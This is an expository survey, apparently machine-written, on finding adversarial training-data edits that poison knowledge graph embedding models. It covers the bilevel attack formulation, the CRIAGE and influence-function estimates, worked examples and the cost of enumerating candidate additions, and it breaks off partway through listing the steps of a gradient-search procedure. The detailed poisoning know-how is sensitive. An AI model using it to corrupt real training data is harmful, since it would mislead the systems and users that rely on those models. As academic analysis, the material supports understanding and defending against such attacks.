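# Enumeration and continuous relaxation in the search for adversarial edits to discrete training data

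## What is the attacker searching for, and why is the search hard?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers can do this because gathering and labelling data is expensive, so many developers use data from outside sources that they cannot fully check. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, sorts these attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack lowers the accuracy of the whole model. A targeted attack changes the model's predictions in a few chosen cases. A backdoor attack makes the model give a wrong answer whenever a particular pattern appears in an input.

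*RAG Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on knowledge graphs have mostly been targeted. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts called triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2024) gives the example (Biden, presidentOf, USA). Search engines, recommendation systems and question-answering systems use these graphs, but many facts are missing from them. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) notes that more than 66% of the people in Freebase and DBpedia, two well-known knowledge graphs, have no recorded birthplace. Link prediction is the task of filling these gaps with a model that learns from the recorded facts and estimates which missing ones are true.

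Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, attacked models of this kind. One of their graphs was YAGO3-10, whose training set holds about 1.08 million facts, many of them about people. In one case, the attacker could add a single false fact and wanted to lower the score of the prediction (Princess Henriette, hasChild, Violante Bavaria) as much as possible after retraining. The search returned (Al Jazira Club, playsFor, Violante Bavaria), which would literally mean that a football club plays for a princess.

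The false fact has the same object as the target fact, Violante Bavaria, but never mentions Henriette and contradicts nothing about her. To fit the false fact, training has to shift the model's representation of Violante Bavaria towards something one plays for and away from somebody's child. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that most of their added facts changed the object's apparent type in this way. Few people would have guessed this edit, so the attacker needs a search.

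A poisoning attacker edits the training data, while an evasion attacker distorts an input at test time, for instance by altering an image until a trained classifier mislabels it. An evasion attacker can try an input, look at the answer and try again, but a poisoner learns the true effect of an edit only after a model has trained on it. Link prediction offers little to distort at test time, since a query is just a subject and a relation, each chosen from a fixed list.

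### How the model scores a fact

The models in question give every entity and every relation an embedding, a learned vector of perhaps 200 numbers, and compute a score for any triple from its three vectors. DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, introduced, has one of the simplest scoring functions. It multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the results:

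$$\psi(s,r,o)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} e_{s,i}\,e_{r,i}\,e_{o,i}$$

Here $e_s$, $e_r$ and $e_o$ are the embeddings of the subject, relation and object, $d$ is their length, and $i$ indexes their positions. A logistic function turns the score into a probability. Training raises the scores of recorded facts and lowers those of corrupted ones, which are made by replacing the subject or object with another entity.

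Suppose that $d=2$, with subject (1, 2), relation (1, 0.5) and object (2, −1). The products are 2 and −1, so the score is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. If retraining moves the object's vector to (1, −2) and leaves the other two unchanged, the score drops to −1 and the probability to about 0.27. The attacker in the Violante case wants a shift like this one, and can cause it only by changing the facts the model learns from.

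Researchers usually report the damage in ranks, because a raw score means little on its own. To test the triple $(s,r,o)$, they put every entity in the object's place in turn, sort the resulting triples by score and note the position of the correct one. They then do the same for the subject. In the usual "filtered" version they first strike out other triples already known to be true, so that a correct answer loses no places to another correct answer. Two summaries of the ranks $r_1,\dots,r_n$ recur throughout the literature:

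$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_j},\qquad \text{Hits@1}=\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{j : r_j=1\}\bigr|$$

MRR is the mean reciprocal rank, and Hits@1 is the share of cases in which the correct answer comes first. For three test facts with ranks 1, 2 and 10, MRR is 0.53 and Hits@1 is 0.33. If an attack pushes the first fact down one place, MRR falls to 0.37 and Hits@1 to zero. If it instead pushes the third from rank 10 to rank 100, MRR falls only to 0.50 and Hits@1 does not change. An attacker trying to lower either measure therefore gains most by pushing down answers at the top of the list. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, add that neither measure is comparable between graphs of different sizes, since a high rank is harder to reach among more candidates.

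The choice of targets matters at least as much. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) attacked only facts that the model already ranked in its top ten. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, their DistMult model had an MRR of 0.42 over the full test set and 0.90 over those targets. An attack can lower the MRR much further on those targets, so a reported drop means little without the MRR before the attack.

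An edit can also lower an answer's score without changing its rank. An added fact about Violante Bavaria mainly moves her own vector. If the test question is "Who is Henriette's child?", the rival answers have their own vectors, so a lower score for Violante lowers her rank. But if the question is "Who is Violante's parent?", every candidate's score uses the same shifted vector, so all the scores may fall together and leave the order unchanged.

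### Two nested optimisations

The attacker's problem has one optimisation inside another. Write $G$ for the original training graph, $(s,r,o)$ for the target and $C$ for the candidate set, meaning all the edits that the attacker is allowed to consider. The attacker picks a set of edits $A$ from $C$, containing at most $B$ edits, where $B$ is the budget. The problem is then

$$\min_{A\subseteq C,\;|A|\le B}\ \psi_{\theta^*(A)}(s,r,o)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(A)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(G\oplus A;\,\theta)$$

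Here $\theta$ is everything the model learns, which in DistMult means all the embeddings. The edited graph is $G\oplus A$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that training minimises. Training on the edited graph produces the embeddings $\theta^*(A)$, and $\psi_{\theta^*(A)}$ is the scoring function that uses them. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training by a victim who doesn't know about the attack. The outer problem, on the left, is the attacker's. An attacker who wants a false fact to look true maximises the score instead.

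With a budget of one edit, this becomes the problem that Pezeshkpour and colleagues solve. They look for the edit with the largest $\Delta=\psi-\overline{\psi}$, the target's score before the edit minus its score after retraining. Since $\psi$ is the same for every edit, the edit with the largest $\Delta$ also gives the target its lowest final score.

The nested form is also standard outside knowledge graphs. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, gives it for classifiers, with the attacker maximising the error on clean data in the outer problem. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between the two levels. The attacker trains a model until the inner problem converges, uses the trained model to improve the poisoned data, and trains again. When the data are real numbers, the attacker can improve them by taking a small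 step along a gradient. In the regression attack in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), for example, the attacker shifts the recorded responses of real data points, within a total budget, and can adjust each shift by a small amount. A triple allows no such step, because there is no intermediate value between playsFor and hasChild, and a fact is either in the graph or out of it.

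Training an embedding model is a non-convex problem, so two runs on the same data can produce different embeddings. $\theta^*(A)$ is therefore best understood as whatever the victim's training run reaches, and the attacker can't be sure whether an edit that works on one run will work on the next.

### What the attacker knows and may change

Most of this research assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the victim's model in full. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual setup, in which the attacker knows the architecture and can read the learned embeddings but can influence them only by editing the training facts. Few real attackers would have this much access. Cinà and colleagues defend the assumption as a worst-case analysis that is useful for testing defences, and point out that an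 attacker with less knowledge can often train a substitute model and attack that. Full access also does not always seem necessary. In *LLMAtKGE* (2025), a language model chooses the edits without seeing inside the victim, and in many cases this attack performed nearly as well as white-box attacks or better.

Budgets are small but vary considerably. Pezeshkpour and colleagues allow one edit per target. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) varied the budget by graph. They allowed four deletions or eight additions per target on FB15k, a dense extract from Freebase, and one deletion or six additions on the sparser WN18. They also tried indirect attacks, which edit facts about the target's neighbours and let the effect spread, with budgets of up to 60 additions per target. They call their direct budgets low enough to go unnoticed. That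 is harder to accept for the indirect ones, because they attacked 100 targets at once, so 60 additions each could mean as many as 6,000 false facts.

Another restriction, used by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, is to consider only triples that share the target's object, of the form $(s',r',o)$ with any subject $s'$ and any relation $r'$. Zhang and colleagues explain that entities are better targets than relations because a relation appears in so many facts that a handful of edits will barely move its vector, while an entity may appear in only a few facts.

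### Few facts to delete, millions to add

Under this restriction, the attacker has far fewer possible deletions to search than additions. The attacker can delete only facts that the graph already contains about the object. For Violante Bavaria, these include the fact that Ferdinand Maria is her father, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues use its removal as their example of a deletion that changes the prediction. An addition can combine any entity with any relation, which in YAGO3-10 gives 123,170 × 37, or about 4.56 million, candidates for one target.

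The table shows the same arithmetic for the four graphs in their experiments. Its last column gives the average number of facts that share an object, which is the number of training facts divided by the number of entities.

| Graph | Entities | Relations | Possible additions per target | Possible deletions, average object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 14 | 56 | 784 | 114 |
| Kinship | 104 | 26 | 2,704 | 39 |
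| WN18 | 40,943 | 18 | 736,974 | 3.5 |
| YAGO3-10 | 123,170 | 37 | 4,557,290 | 8.8 |

The count of additions includes the few triples already in the graph, and the number of facts per object varies widely around the average, since a country is the object of far more facts than a minor princess. Even after correcting for both, there are far more possible additions than deletions. For FB15k-237, a cleaned version of FB15k, Bhardwaj and colleagues put the additions in the millions and the deletions in the thousands at most. The difference also grows with the graph, because more entities mean more possible additions for every target, while the number of facts about a typical object may hardly change.

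A larger budget makes the search much harder, because edits can interact and the attacker would ideally judge them as a group. Nine deletable facts form 36 pairs, while the 4.56 million possible additions form about $10^{13}$ pairs.

Other discrete records raise the same problem. In graphs, the possible edits listed in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) are adding or deleting edges and changing link weights, which may be whole numbers. In text, the records are sequences of tokens, and the attacks in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) depend on finding a few words that, when replaced, corrupt the graph that software later builds from the text.

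### Two factors in the cost

The time a complete search takes is the number of candidates multiplied by the time needed to judge each one. To judge a candidate accurately, the attacker makes the edit, retrains the model and measures the target's new score. If retraining takes an hour, for example, testing nine candidate deletions takes nine hours, and testing 4.56 million candidate additions takes about 520 years.

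Whether there are too many possible additions to go through depends on how long each one takes to evaluate, although Bhardwaj and colleagues, in their paper on attribution methods, treat the number of additions and the computation needed to retrain for each one as separate obstacles. If an effect estimate, a quick approximation of what retraining would do, took a thousandth of a second per candidate, the attacker could score every addition for one target in about 76 minutes. Doing the same for all 5,000 test facts in YAGO3-10 would take some 260 days on a single processor, and scoring every pair of additions for one target would take more than 300 years. So a quick estimate makes the one-edit search feasible for a few targets, but the number of candidates becomes the main difficulty again when the number of targets or the number of edits allowed grows.

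Two kinds of search deal with that number differently. In enumeration, or brute force, the attacker scores every candidate and takes the best. If there are too many candidates, the attacker can shorten the list first, as Zhang and colleagues do by scoring only a sample of the possible additions. In continuous relaxation, the attacker optimises a vector of $d$ real numbers instead of choosing a subject and a relation directly, following the gradient of the estimated damage. The work then depends on the length of the vector and the number of steps, not on the number of possible facts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used enumeration for deletions and the gradient for additions. The vector found by a gradient search may not match any subject and relation in the graph, so the attacker still has to decode it into a valid triple.

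## How does enumeration work, and when is it enough?

Enumeration requires a list of candidate edits and a score for each one. The list is easy to write down, so nearly all the difficulty is in computing the scores.

### Retraining as the yardstick

Retraining is the gold standard because the retrained score defines the effect of an edit. If a false fact about Violante Bavaria also slightly shifts her father's vector, and that shift affects the target, the retrained score includes that indirect effect.

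Pezeshkpour and colleagues note that the time for each training run grows at least in proportion to the size of the graph. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, call retraining once per candidate prohibitively slow even for deletions, where there are only as many candidates as training examples.

A single retraining run is also a noisy measurement. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the effect of leaving out one record depends heavily on the randomness of training. In a graph of a million facts, the effect of one fact can easily be smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data. An attacker can average over several runs, which multiplies the computation, or restart training from the parameters already learned, as Koh and Liang did for a small image classifier. Restarting removes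 much of the noise, but it measures a slightly different effect from the one on the victim's model, which will be trained from new random numbers.

### A shortcut through one vector

Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore derived an effect estimate, the core of their method CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits). It applies to models with scores of the form $\psi(s,r,o)=z\cdot e_o$, where the vector $z$ depends only on the subject and the relation. In DistMult, $z$ is the position-by-position product of $e_s$ and $e_r$. In ConvE, the convolutional model of Dettmers and colleagues, a small neural network computes $z$. Below, $z$ is the vector for the target $(s,r,o)$, and $z'$ is the vector for the candidate $(s',r',o)$, which has the same object.

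The main simplification is that only the object's embedding moves. If $\bar e_o$ is its position after retraining, then

$$\overline{\psi}-\psi \approx z\cdot(\bar e_o-e_o)$$

Pezeshkpour and colleagues argue that the edit affects $o$ directly and $s$ and $r$ only indirectly, and that accounting for the indirect effects would require third derivatives of the loss. Their estimate therefore assumes that only Violante Bavaria's embedding changes, which overstates the attack's effect a little. Training can also fit (Al Jazira Club, playsFor, Violante Bavaria) by changing the football club's embedding, and probably will if the club appears in few other facts.

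With everything else fixed, finding $e_o$ is a logistic regression in which each training example about $o$ supplies an input vector and a true-or-false label. An added fact contributes one more example, with loss $-\log\sigma(z'\cdot e_o)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Let $p=\sigma(z'\cdot e_o)$ be the probability that the model gives the candidate before the edit. With respect to $e_o$, the new term has gradient $-(1-p)z'$ and Hessian $p(1-p)\,z'z'^{\top}$.

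Before the edit, training has converged, so the gradient of the old loss at $e_o$ is zero. After retraining, the gradient of the old loss plus the new term must be zero at $\bar e_o$. Approximating that gradient by a straight line starting from $e_o$ gives

$$0\approx-(1-p)\,z'+\bigl(H+p(1-p)\,z'z'^{\top}\bigr)(\bar e_o-e_o)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the old loss with respect to $e_o$ alone. It has $d\times d$ entries, however large the graph is. Solving for the movement and multiplying by $z$ gives the estimate:

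$$\overline{\psi}-\psi\approx(1-p)\;z^{\top}\bigl(H+p(1-p)\,z'z'^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}z'$$

As written, every candidate needs its own matrix inverse, because $z'$ appears inside the brackets. But the candidate adds only a vector times its own transpose, and for that case the Sherman–Morrison identity, a standard result in linear algebra, supplies the new inverse from the old one. The estimate becomes

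$$\overline{\psi}-\psi\approx\frac{(1-p)\;z^{\top}H^{-1}z'}{1+p(1-p)\;z'^{\top}H^{-1}z'}$$

A negative value means that the target's score falls, so an attacker who wants to suppress the target looks for the lowest one.

The factor $1-p$ measures how implausible the candidate is under the model, so a fact the model already rates as likely exerts almost no pull on $e_o$. The term $z^{\top}H^{-1}z'$ measures how far that pull moves $e_o$ along the target's direction, and it is largest in directions that the existing facts constrain only weakly. If an object has many facts, $H$ is large and $e_o$ hardly moves. The denominator accounts for the pull weakening as $e_o$ moves in response.

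This derivation does not exactly fit one detail of the training set-up. Pezeshkpour and colleagues follow Dettmers and colleagues in training each subject-relation pair against all entities at once. If $(s',r')$ already occurs with another object, then $o$ is already a negative example for it, so adding the fact flips a label instead of adding an example. The factor $1-p$ then drops out of the numerator, and the denominator becomes 1. For an implausible fact, $p$ is near zero and the two versions of the formula nearly agree.

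Deleting a fact removes its gradient and curvature from the loss, so the numerator changes sign and the plus in the denominator should become a minus. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' printed deletion formula keeps the plus. The resulting error is small when $h=p(1-p)\,z'^{\top}H^{-1}z'$ is small, as it is for an object with many facts. When $h$ is 0.5, dividing by 1.5 instead of 0.5 makes the estimate three times too small. Because $h$ differs from fact to fact, the wrong sign can also change the order of the candidates.

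### The influence function

The older and more general tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics into machine learning. They imagine giving one training record slightly more weight, work out how all the model's parameters respond, and extrapolate to removing the record entirely. With $\theta$ for all the parameters, $x$ for the training record, $t$ for the test case and $L$ for the loss on a single record, the effect of extra weight on the test loss is

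$$-\nabla_\theta L(t)^{\top}\,H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Both estimates multiply a gradient for the target, an inverse Hessian and a gradient for the candidate. But $H_\theta$ covers every parameter, so the influence function also accounts for changes in the parameters for subjects and relations. It leaves out the record's own curvature, because Koh and Liang keep only terms proportional to the tiny change in the record's weight. The same omission occurs when the formula is used for additions. For example, *CUPID* (2025), which uses influence functions to select training data for robots, excludes a new record from the Hessian when estimating its effect.

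Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, they added a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, and the correlation was still 0.86.

The CRIAGE estimate is a single Newton step restricted to one embedding. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) compared Newton steps with influence functions for logistic regression on image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the records. The influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, most of all when there were few records per dimension, while the Newton step stayed close to the true effect. Their theoretical follow-up, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), analyses logistic regression with $n$ random records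 in $d$ dimensions. When one record is removed, the Newton step's error scales as $d/n^2$ and its distance from the influence function as $d^{3/2}/n^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. The ratio of that distance to the error scales as $\sqrt d$, which is about 14 at $d=200$. This is only a rough guide for knowledge graphs, because the proof assumes that $d$ is far below $\sqrt n$, which may not hold for an object with only a few facts.

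The obvious drawback of the influence function is that it requires the full Hessian. A DistMult model of YAGO3-10 with 200 numbers per embedding has about 24.6 million parameters, so $H_\theta$ would have about $6\times10^{14}$ entries, compared with 40,000 for the Hessian of a single object's embedding. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran out of memory on anything larger than very small graphs with ten-dimensional embeddings, and concluded that influence functions were infeasible for real graphs.

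That conclusion was too strong, because Koh and Liang had already shown how to avoid building the matrix. For each target, they approximate the vector $H_\theta^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(t)$, and then each candidate requires one gradient and one dot product. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this method with 200-dimensional DistMult models in their study of attribution methods. Choosing deletions for 100 targets took about 4,750 seconds on each of two benchmark graphs, or 48 seconds per target. CRIAGE took 2 seconds on one graph and 75 on the other. The influence function is therefore slow, but practical for an attacker with a few targets.

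### Does the estimate put edits in the right order?

An attacker choosing a single edit can use an estimate that gets every effect wrong by the same factor, as long as it ranks the edits correctly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this ranking on the two smallest graphs, Nations and Kinship, using ten-dimensional embeddings and ten random targets for each graph. For deletions, they removed every fact about the target's object one at a time, retraining after each removal. For additions, they drew 200 random triples with the target's object and retrained after adding each one separately. They compared the true ranking with the ranking from each estimate.

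Each cell below gives Spearman's $\rho$ and then Kendall's $\tau$. Both measure the correlation between two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Graph and edit | Model's own score for the candidate | Influence function without Hessian | CRIAGE estimate | Full influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations, adding | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
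| Nations, removing | −0.01 / −0.01 | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| Kinship, adding | −0.09 / −0.06 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Kinship, removing | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.98 |

The model's confidence in a fact does not help predict the fact's effect on the target. Comparing raw gradients works moderately well on Kinship but hardly at all on Nations, so the Hessian is essential at least on Nations. The full influence function does slightly better than CRIAGE, which suggests that the movement of the other embeddings matters more in these graphs than the candidate's own curvature. The curvature term should be small with only ten dimensions and dozens of facts per object.

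A $\tau$ of 0.84 means that about 8% of all pairs of candidates are in the wrong order. That is excellent for most purposes, but less reassuring for a search that keeps only the best of several million candidates, because the winner is often a candidate whose effect the estimate exaggerates. A correlation over 200 random candidates is also weak evidence about the ranking at the very top.

The test graphs were also unusually favourable. Objects in Nations and Kinship have many facts each, so adding one changes the model only slightly and a linear approximation should hold. Objects in WN18 have far fewer facts, and the working models have far more than ten dimensions. No comparable retraining test supports the estimate under those conditions. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a related problem when they ran CRIAGE against ConvE. The Hessian had no inverse, and the method stopped with an error. They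 add that there is no systematic way to prevent this by adjusting the victim's training settings.

### Six additions worked by hand

As a two-dimensional example, suppose that the model is DistMult, $H$ is the identity matrix, the object's embedding is $e_o=(1,0)$ and the target's vector is $z=(1,1)$, so the target's score is 1. The attacker may add one fact about $o$, using one of three entities, $a=(1,2)$, $b=(-1,1)$ and $c=(0.5,-1)$, and one of two relations, $r_1=(1,1)$ and $r_2=(1,-1)$.

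For the pair $(b,r_2)$, the position-by-position product is $z'=(-1,-1)$. Its score with the object is −1, so $p\approx0.27$. The product $z\cdot z'$ is −2, and $z'\cdot z'$ is 2. The numerator is $0.73\times(-2)=-1.46$ and the denominator is $1+0.197\times2=1.39$, so the estimated change is −1.05.

The table lists all six additions. The first-order column omits the denominator, as an influence function would. The last column is exact if the old loss is quadratic around $e_o$. In that case the new fact moves the object to $e_o+t z'$, where $t$ solves $t=1-\sigma(z'\cdot e_o+t\,z'\cdot z')$.

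| Added pair | $z'$ | $p$ | $z\cdot z'$ | First-order change | CRIAGE estimate | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,r_1)$ | (1, 2) | 0.73 | 3 | +0.81 | +0.41 | +0.45 |
| $(a,r_2)$ | (1, −2) | 0.73 | −1 | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| $(b,r_1)$ | (−1, 1) | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(b,r_2)$ | (−1, −1) | 0.27 | −2 | −1.46 | −1.05 | −1.00 |
| $(c,r_1)$ | (0.5, −1) | 0.62 | −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
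| $(c,r_2)$ | (0.5, 1) | 0.62 | 1.5 | +0.57 | +0.44 | +0.44 |

The pair $(b,r_2)$ ranks first by a wide margin on every measure. Its vector points directly away from the target's, and its pull is strong because the model assigns it a low probability. After retraining, the object sits at (0.5, −0.5) and the target's score is exactly 0, a probability of one half. The pair $(b,r_1)$ has an equally low probability, but it pulls at right angles to $z$ and so leaves the target's score unchanged.

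The values in the first-order column overstate every effect, by as much as 80% for the long vectors made from $a$. Even the CRIAGE estimate misorders two of the weaker edits, ranking $(c,r_1)$ just ahead of $(a,r_2)$ when the exact changes are −0.148 and −0.149, respectively. This error makes little difference to the attacker, because the two edits do nearly the same damage.

### The price of scoring every addition

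Enumerating the possible additions is intractable if each candidate requires a retraining run, but tractable if the 2019 estimate is used instead. Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe the additions as "intractable to enumerate", and Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the judgement two years later.

For YAGO3-10 with $d=200$, inverting $H$ takes about 8 million operations and is done once for each target object. The vector $H^{-1}z$ is the same for every candidate, so the numerator and the probability $p$ together take around a thousand operations per candidate. The term $z'^{\top}H^{-1}z'$ in the denominator takes the most computation, with 200 × 200 multiplications and as many additions, or about 80,000 operations per candidate. The total for all 4.56 million candidates is roughly $4\times10^{11}$ operations. A desktop processor that performs $10^{11}$ operations a second on matrix arithmetic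 would finish in about four seconds. Building $H$ adds less than a second, even if every subject-relation pair in the training set contributes to it.

The attacker doesn't need to compute most of those denominators. Since $H$ is positive definite, the denominator is never below 1, so the numerator is an upper bound on the damage a candidate can do. The enumeration is still exact if the attacker calculates all the numerators, sorts them, and computes denominators from the largest numerator down until no remaining numerator could beat the best complete score.

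ConvE takes more compute because a neural network must produce each $z'$. Dettmers and colleagues report 64 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass on 128 subject-relation pairs, scored against 100,000 entities. At that speed, all 4.56 million pairs would take about 38 minutes. The vectors don't depend on the target, so the attacker computes them once, stores them in less than 4 gigabytes and reuses them for every target.

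The claim that enumeration is intractable is therefore wrong for the case the authors had in mind, which is one added fact per target on a graph of this size. The previous section assumed a thousandth of a second per candidate, which was far too cautious for this estimate. With the Sherman–Morrison identity, enumeration takes about five hours for all 5,000 test facts. Without it, inverting a fresh matrix for each candidate would take about six minutes per target by the same count, or three weeks for the whole test set. A slow implementation could stretch that to months, which may be closer to what the authors meant.

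### Scoring by a desired shift, and sampling

Zhang and colleagues, also in 2019, enumerate both deletions and additions with a simpler score. They first choose where to move an entity's embedding, then look for facts whose deletion or addition would push it there. Their formulas move the target's subject, but the same steps work for the object, which this section uses to keep the notation consistent.

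They take the gradient of the target's score with respect to the entity's embedding and step against it, since that lowers the score fastest. With a step size $\epsilon$, the desired shift is

$$\delta=-\epsilon\,\frac{\partial\psi(s,r,o)}{\partial e_o}$$

For each possible addition they compare the candidate's score at the desired position with its score at the present one:

$$\eta^{+}=\lambda_2\,\psi(s',r',e_o+\delta)-\lambda_3\,\psi(s',r',e_o)$$

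The attacker chooses the weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. A high score means that the false fact would be more plausible if the entity were where the attacker wants it, so training on that fact should move the entity in that direction. For deletions the comparison is reversed. The best fact to remove is one that is plausible now, and so presumably helps to hold the entity in place, but would be implausible after the shift. With a budget of $M$ edits, the attacker makes the $M$ with the highest scores. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) restates the deletion rule as a way of explaining predictions, since the facts an attacker would most like to remove are also those on which a prediction seems to depend.

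In DistMult the gradient of the target's score is $z$. If both weights are 1, the addition score reduces to $-\epsilon\,z\cdot z'$, which is proportional to the numerator of the CRIAGE estimate with the Hessian and the factor $1-p$ removed. This score would also choose $(b,r_2)$ in the toy example. The figures for Nations suggest that dropping the Hessian can make the estimate less accurate on a real graph, but that experiment did not test Zhang and colleagues' own score against retraining.

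To save time, they score only a random sample of the possible additions, but don't state its size. On a laptop with 4 gigabytes of memory, choosing additions took an average of 3.36 seconds per target, and choosing deletions took 0.13 seconds.

An attacker who scores a random 5% of the candidates has a 95% chance of missing the best one, but the best candidate in the sample will on average rank about 20th overall. With a 20% sample, it will rank about fifth. Whether this matters depends on how quickly the damage falls off near the top of the ranking. If a hundred edits are almost equally harmful, even a 5% sample will contain at least one of them more than 99% of the time, but sampling will usually miss a single edit that is far more harmful than the rest. The loss grows with a larger budget. When the attacker chooses eight additions from a 5% sample, the eighth will rank about 160th overall.

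Because the original sample size was unknown, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried sampling both 5% and 20% of the candidates when they rebuilt the attack. In seven of eight combinations of model and graph, the targets' MRR after the attack differed by no more than 0.02 between the two sample sizes. The exception was TransE, a model that treats a relation as a step from subject to object, on WN18RR, where the larger sample brought the MRR down to 0.81 and the smaller one to 0.86. In most of these cases the attack did little better than random additions, and seeing four times as many candidates doesn't help when the score can't pick out harmful edits. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much sampling would weaken an attacker with an accurate estimate, though such an attacker has little reason to sample on graphs of this size.

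### Where enumeration runs out

The table applies the same operation counts to larger searches, with $d=200$ and $10^{11}$ operations a second. It leaves out the saving from skipped denominators.

| Search | Candidates or sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One addition, one target, YAGO3-10 | $4.6\times10^{6}$ | 4 seconds |
| One addition for each of 5,000 targets | $2.3\times10^{10}$ | 5 hours |
| One addition, one target, graph the size of Freebase | $4\times10^{10}$ | 9 hours |
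| Every pair of additions, one target, YAGO3-10 | $10^{13}$ | 12 hours |
| Every set of three additions, one target, YAGO3-10 | $1.6\times10^{19}$ | at least 5 years |

Enumeration is possible for a single target even on a graph as large as Freebase. The Freebase row uses Zhang and colleagues' figures of 30 million entities and 1,345 relations. Enumeration would take nine hours, which is inconvenient, but skipping denominators could in the best case reduce this to several minutes. For thousands of targets, complete enumeration with full denominators would take years. The embeddings also need a lot of memory, which Dettmers and colleagues put at 33 gigabytes for a 200-dimensional DistMult model of Freebase.

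Enumeration is harder when edits are made jointly. Pairs remain feasible for a single target because the attacker can assemble the estimate for a pair from products of the form $z'^{\top}H^{-1}z''$, where $z''$ belongs to the second added fact, without inverting a new matrix. There are too many sets of three to enumerate, even at one operation each. The usual alternative is to score edits one at a time and take the top few, as Zhang and colleagues do. This assumes that effects add up, which is often false. In the toy example, the fact $(b,r_2)$ lowers the target's score by 1.00, but a second fact with the same vector would lower it by only another 0.51, because the object has already moved most of the way. Adding up single scores therefore favours several near-copies of the best edit over a more varied set that might do more harm.

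Basu, You and Feizi (2019) make the same point about deletions in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. First-order estimates can become inaccurate for groups because removing many records at once changes the parameters a lot. For linear models, adding second-order terms made their estimates more accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that a Newton step for a whole group is accurate but generally needs a new matrix inversion for every group. Their rescaled influence function instead adds up the Newton steps for single records, which makes the search for a group trivial again but ignores interactions between records. A compromise is to search greedily by picking the best edit, updating $e_o$ and $H$, and enumerating again. On YAGO3-10 each edit takes about four seconds, so eight additions take roughly half a minute, but the resulting set isn't guaranteed to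 be the best one.

Computing the estimate can also be the bottleneck. The four-second search depends on a model in which one fact mainly affects one short vector. In a language model, every record affects all the parameters, and computing a record's gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. For a 20-word sentence and the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, this requires around $10^{10}$ operations, more than a hundred thousand times as many as scoring a triple. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with models of roughly this size, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and found that scoring the whole corpus would take too much computation. They instead scored a sample of 5 million sentences, which included only records already in the training data.

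When each score takes this much computation, a fast filter can replace random sampling. The attack in *LLMAtKGE* uses a language model to choose the edit, and running the model on millions of triples one by one would be impractical. Two filters first shrink the candidate set, one based on the meaning of the facts and the other on how central they are in the graph, and the language model chooses from the rest. The result depends on the filters as much as on the scorer, because a harmful edit that they remove is never scored.

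## How does gradient search in a continuous space work?

A gradient measures how the estimated damage changes when a number changes slightly, so the attacker must first represent the choice of edit with real numbers. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do this by letting the vector of the false fact take any value. Most attacks on ordinary graphs, which have nodes and a single type of edge, give every possible edit a weight between 0 (leaving it out) and 1 (making it).

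### Searching for the vector of a false fact

The CRIAGE estimate depends on the false fact only through its vector $z'$. Enumeration tries only the vectors of real subject-relation pairs, while Pezeshkpour and colleagues search all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, the space of vectors with $d$ real entries. With $q=H^{-1}z$, they look for the vector that minimises the same estimate,

$$g(z')=\frac{(1-p)\,q^{\top}z'}{1+p(1-p)\,z'^{\top}H^{-1}z'},\qquad p=\sigma(z'\cdot e_o)$$

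The search goes as follows:

1. Take the embeddings of a model trained on the original graph.
2. Compute $z$, $H^{-1}$ and $q$ for the target.
3. Pick a starting vector $z'$, for instance that of a random pair.
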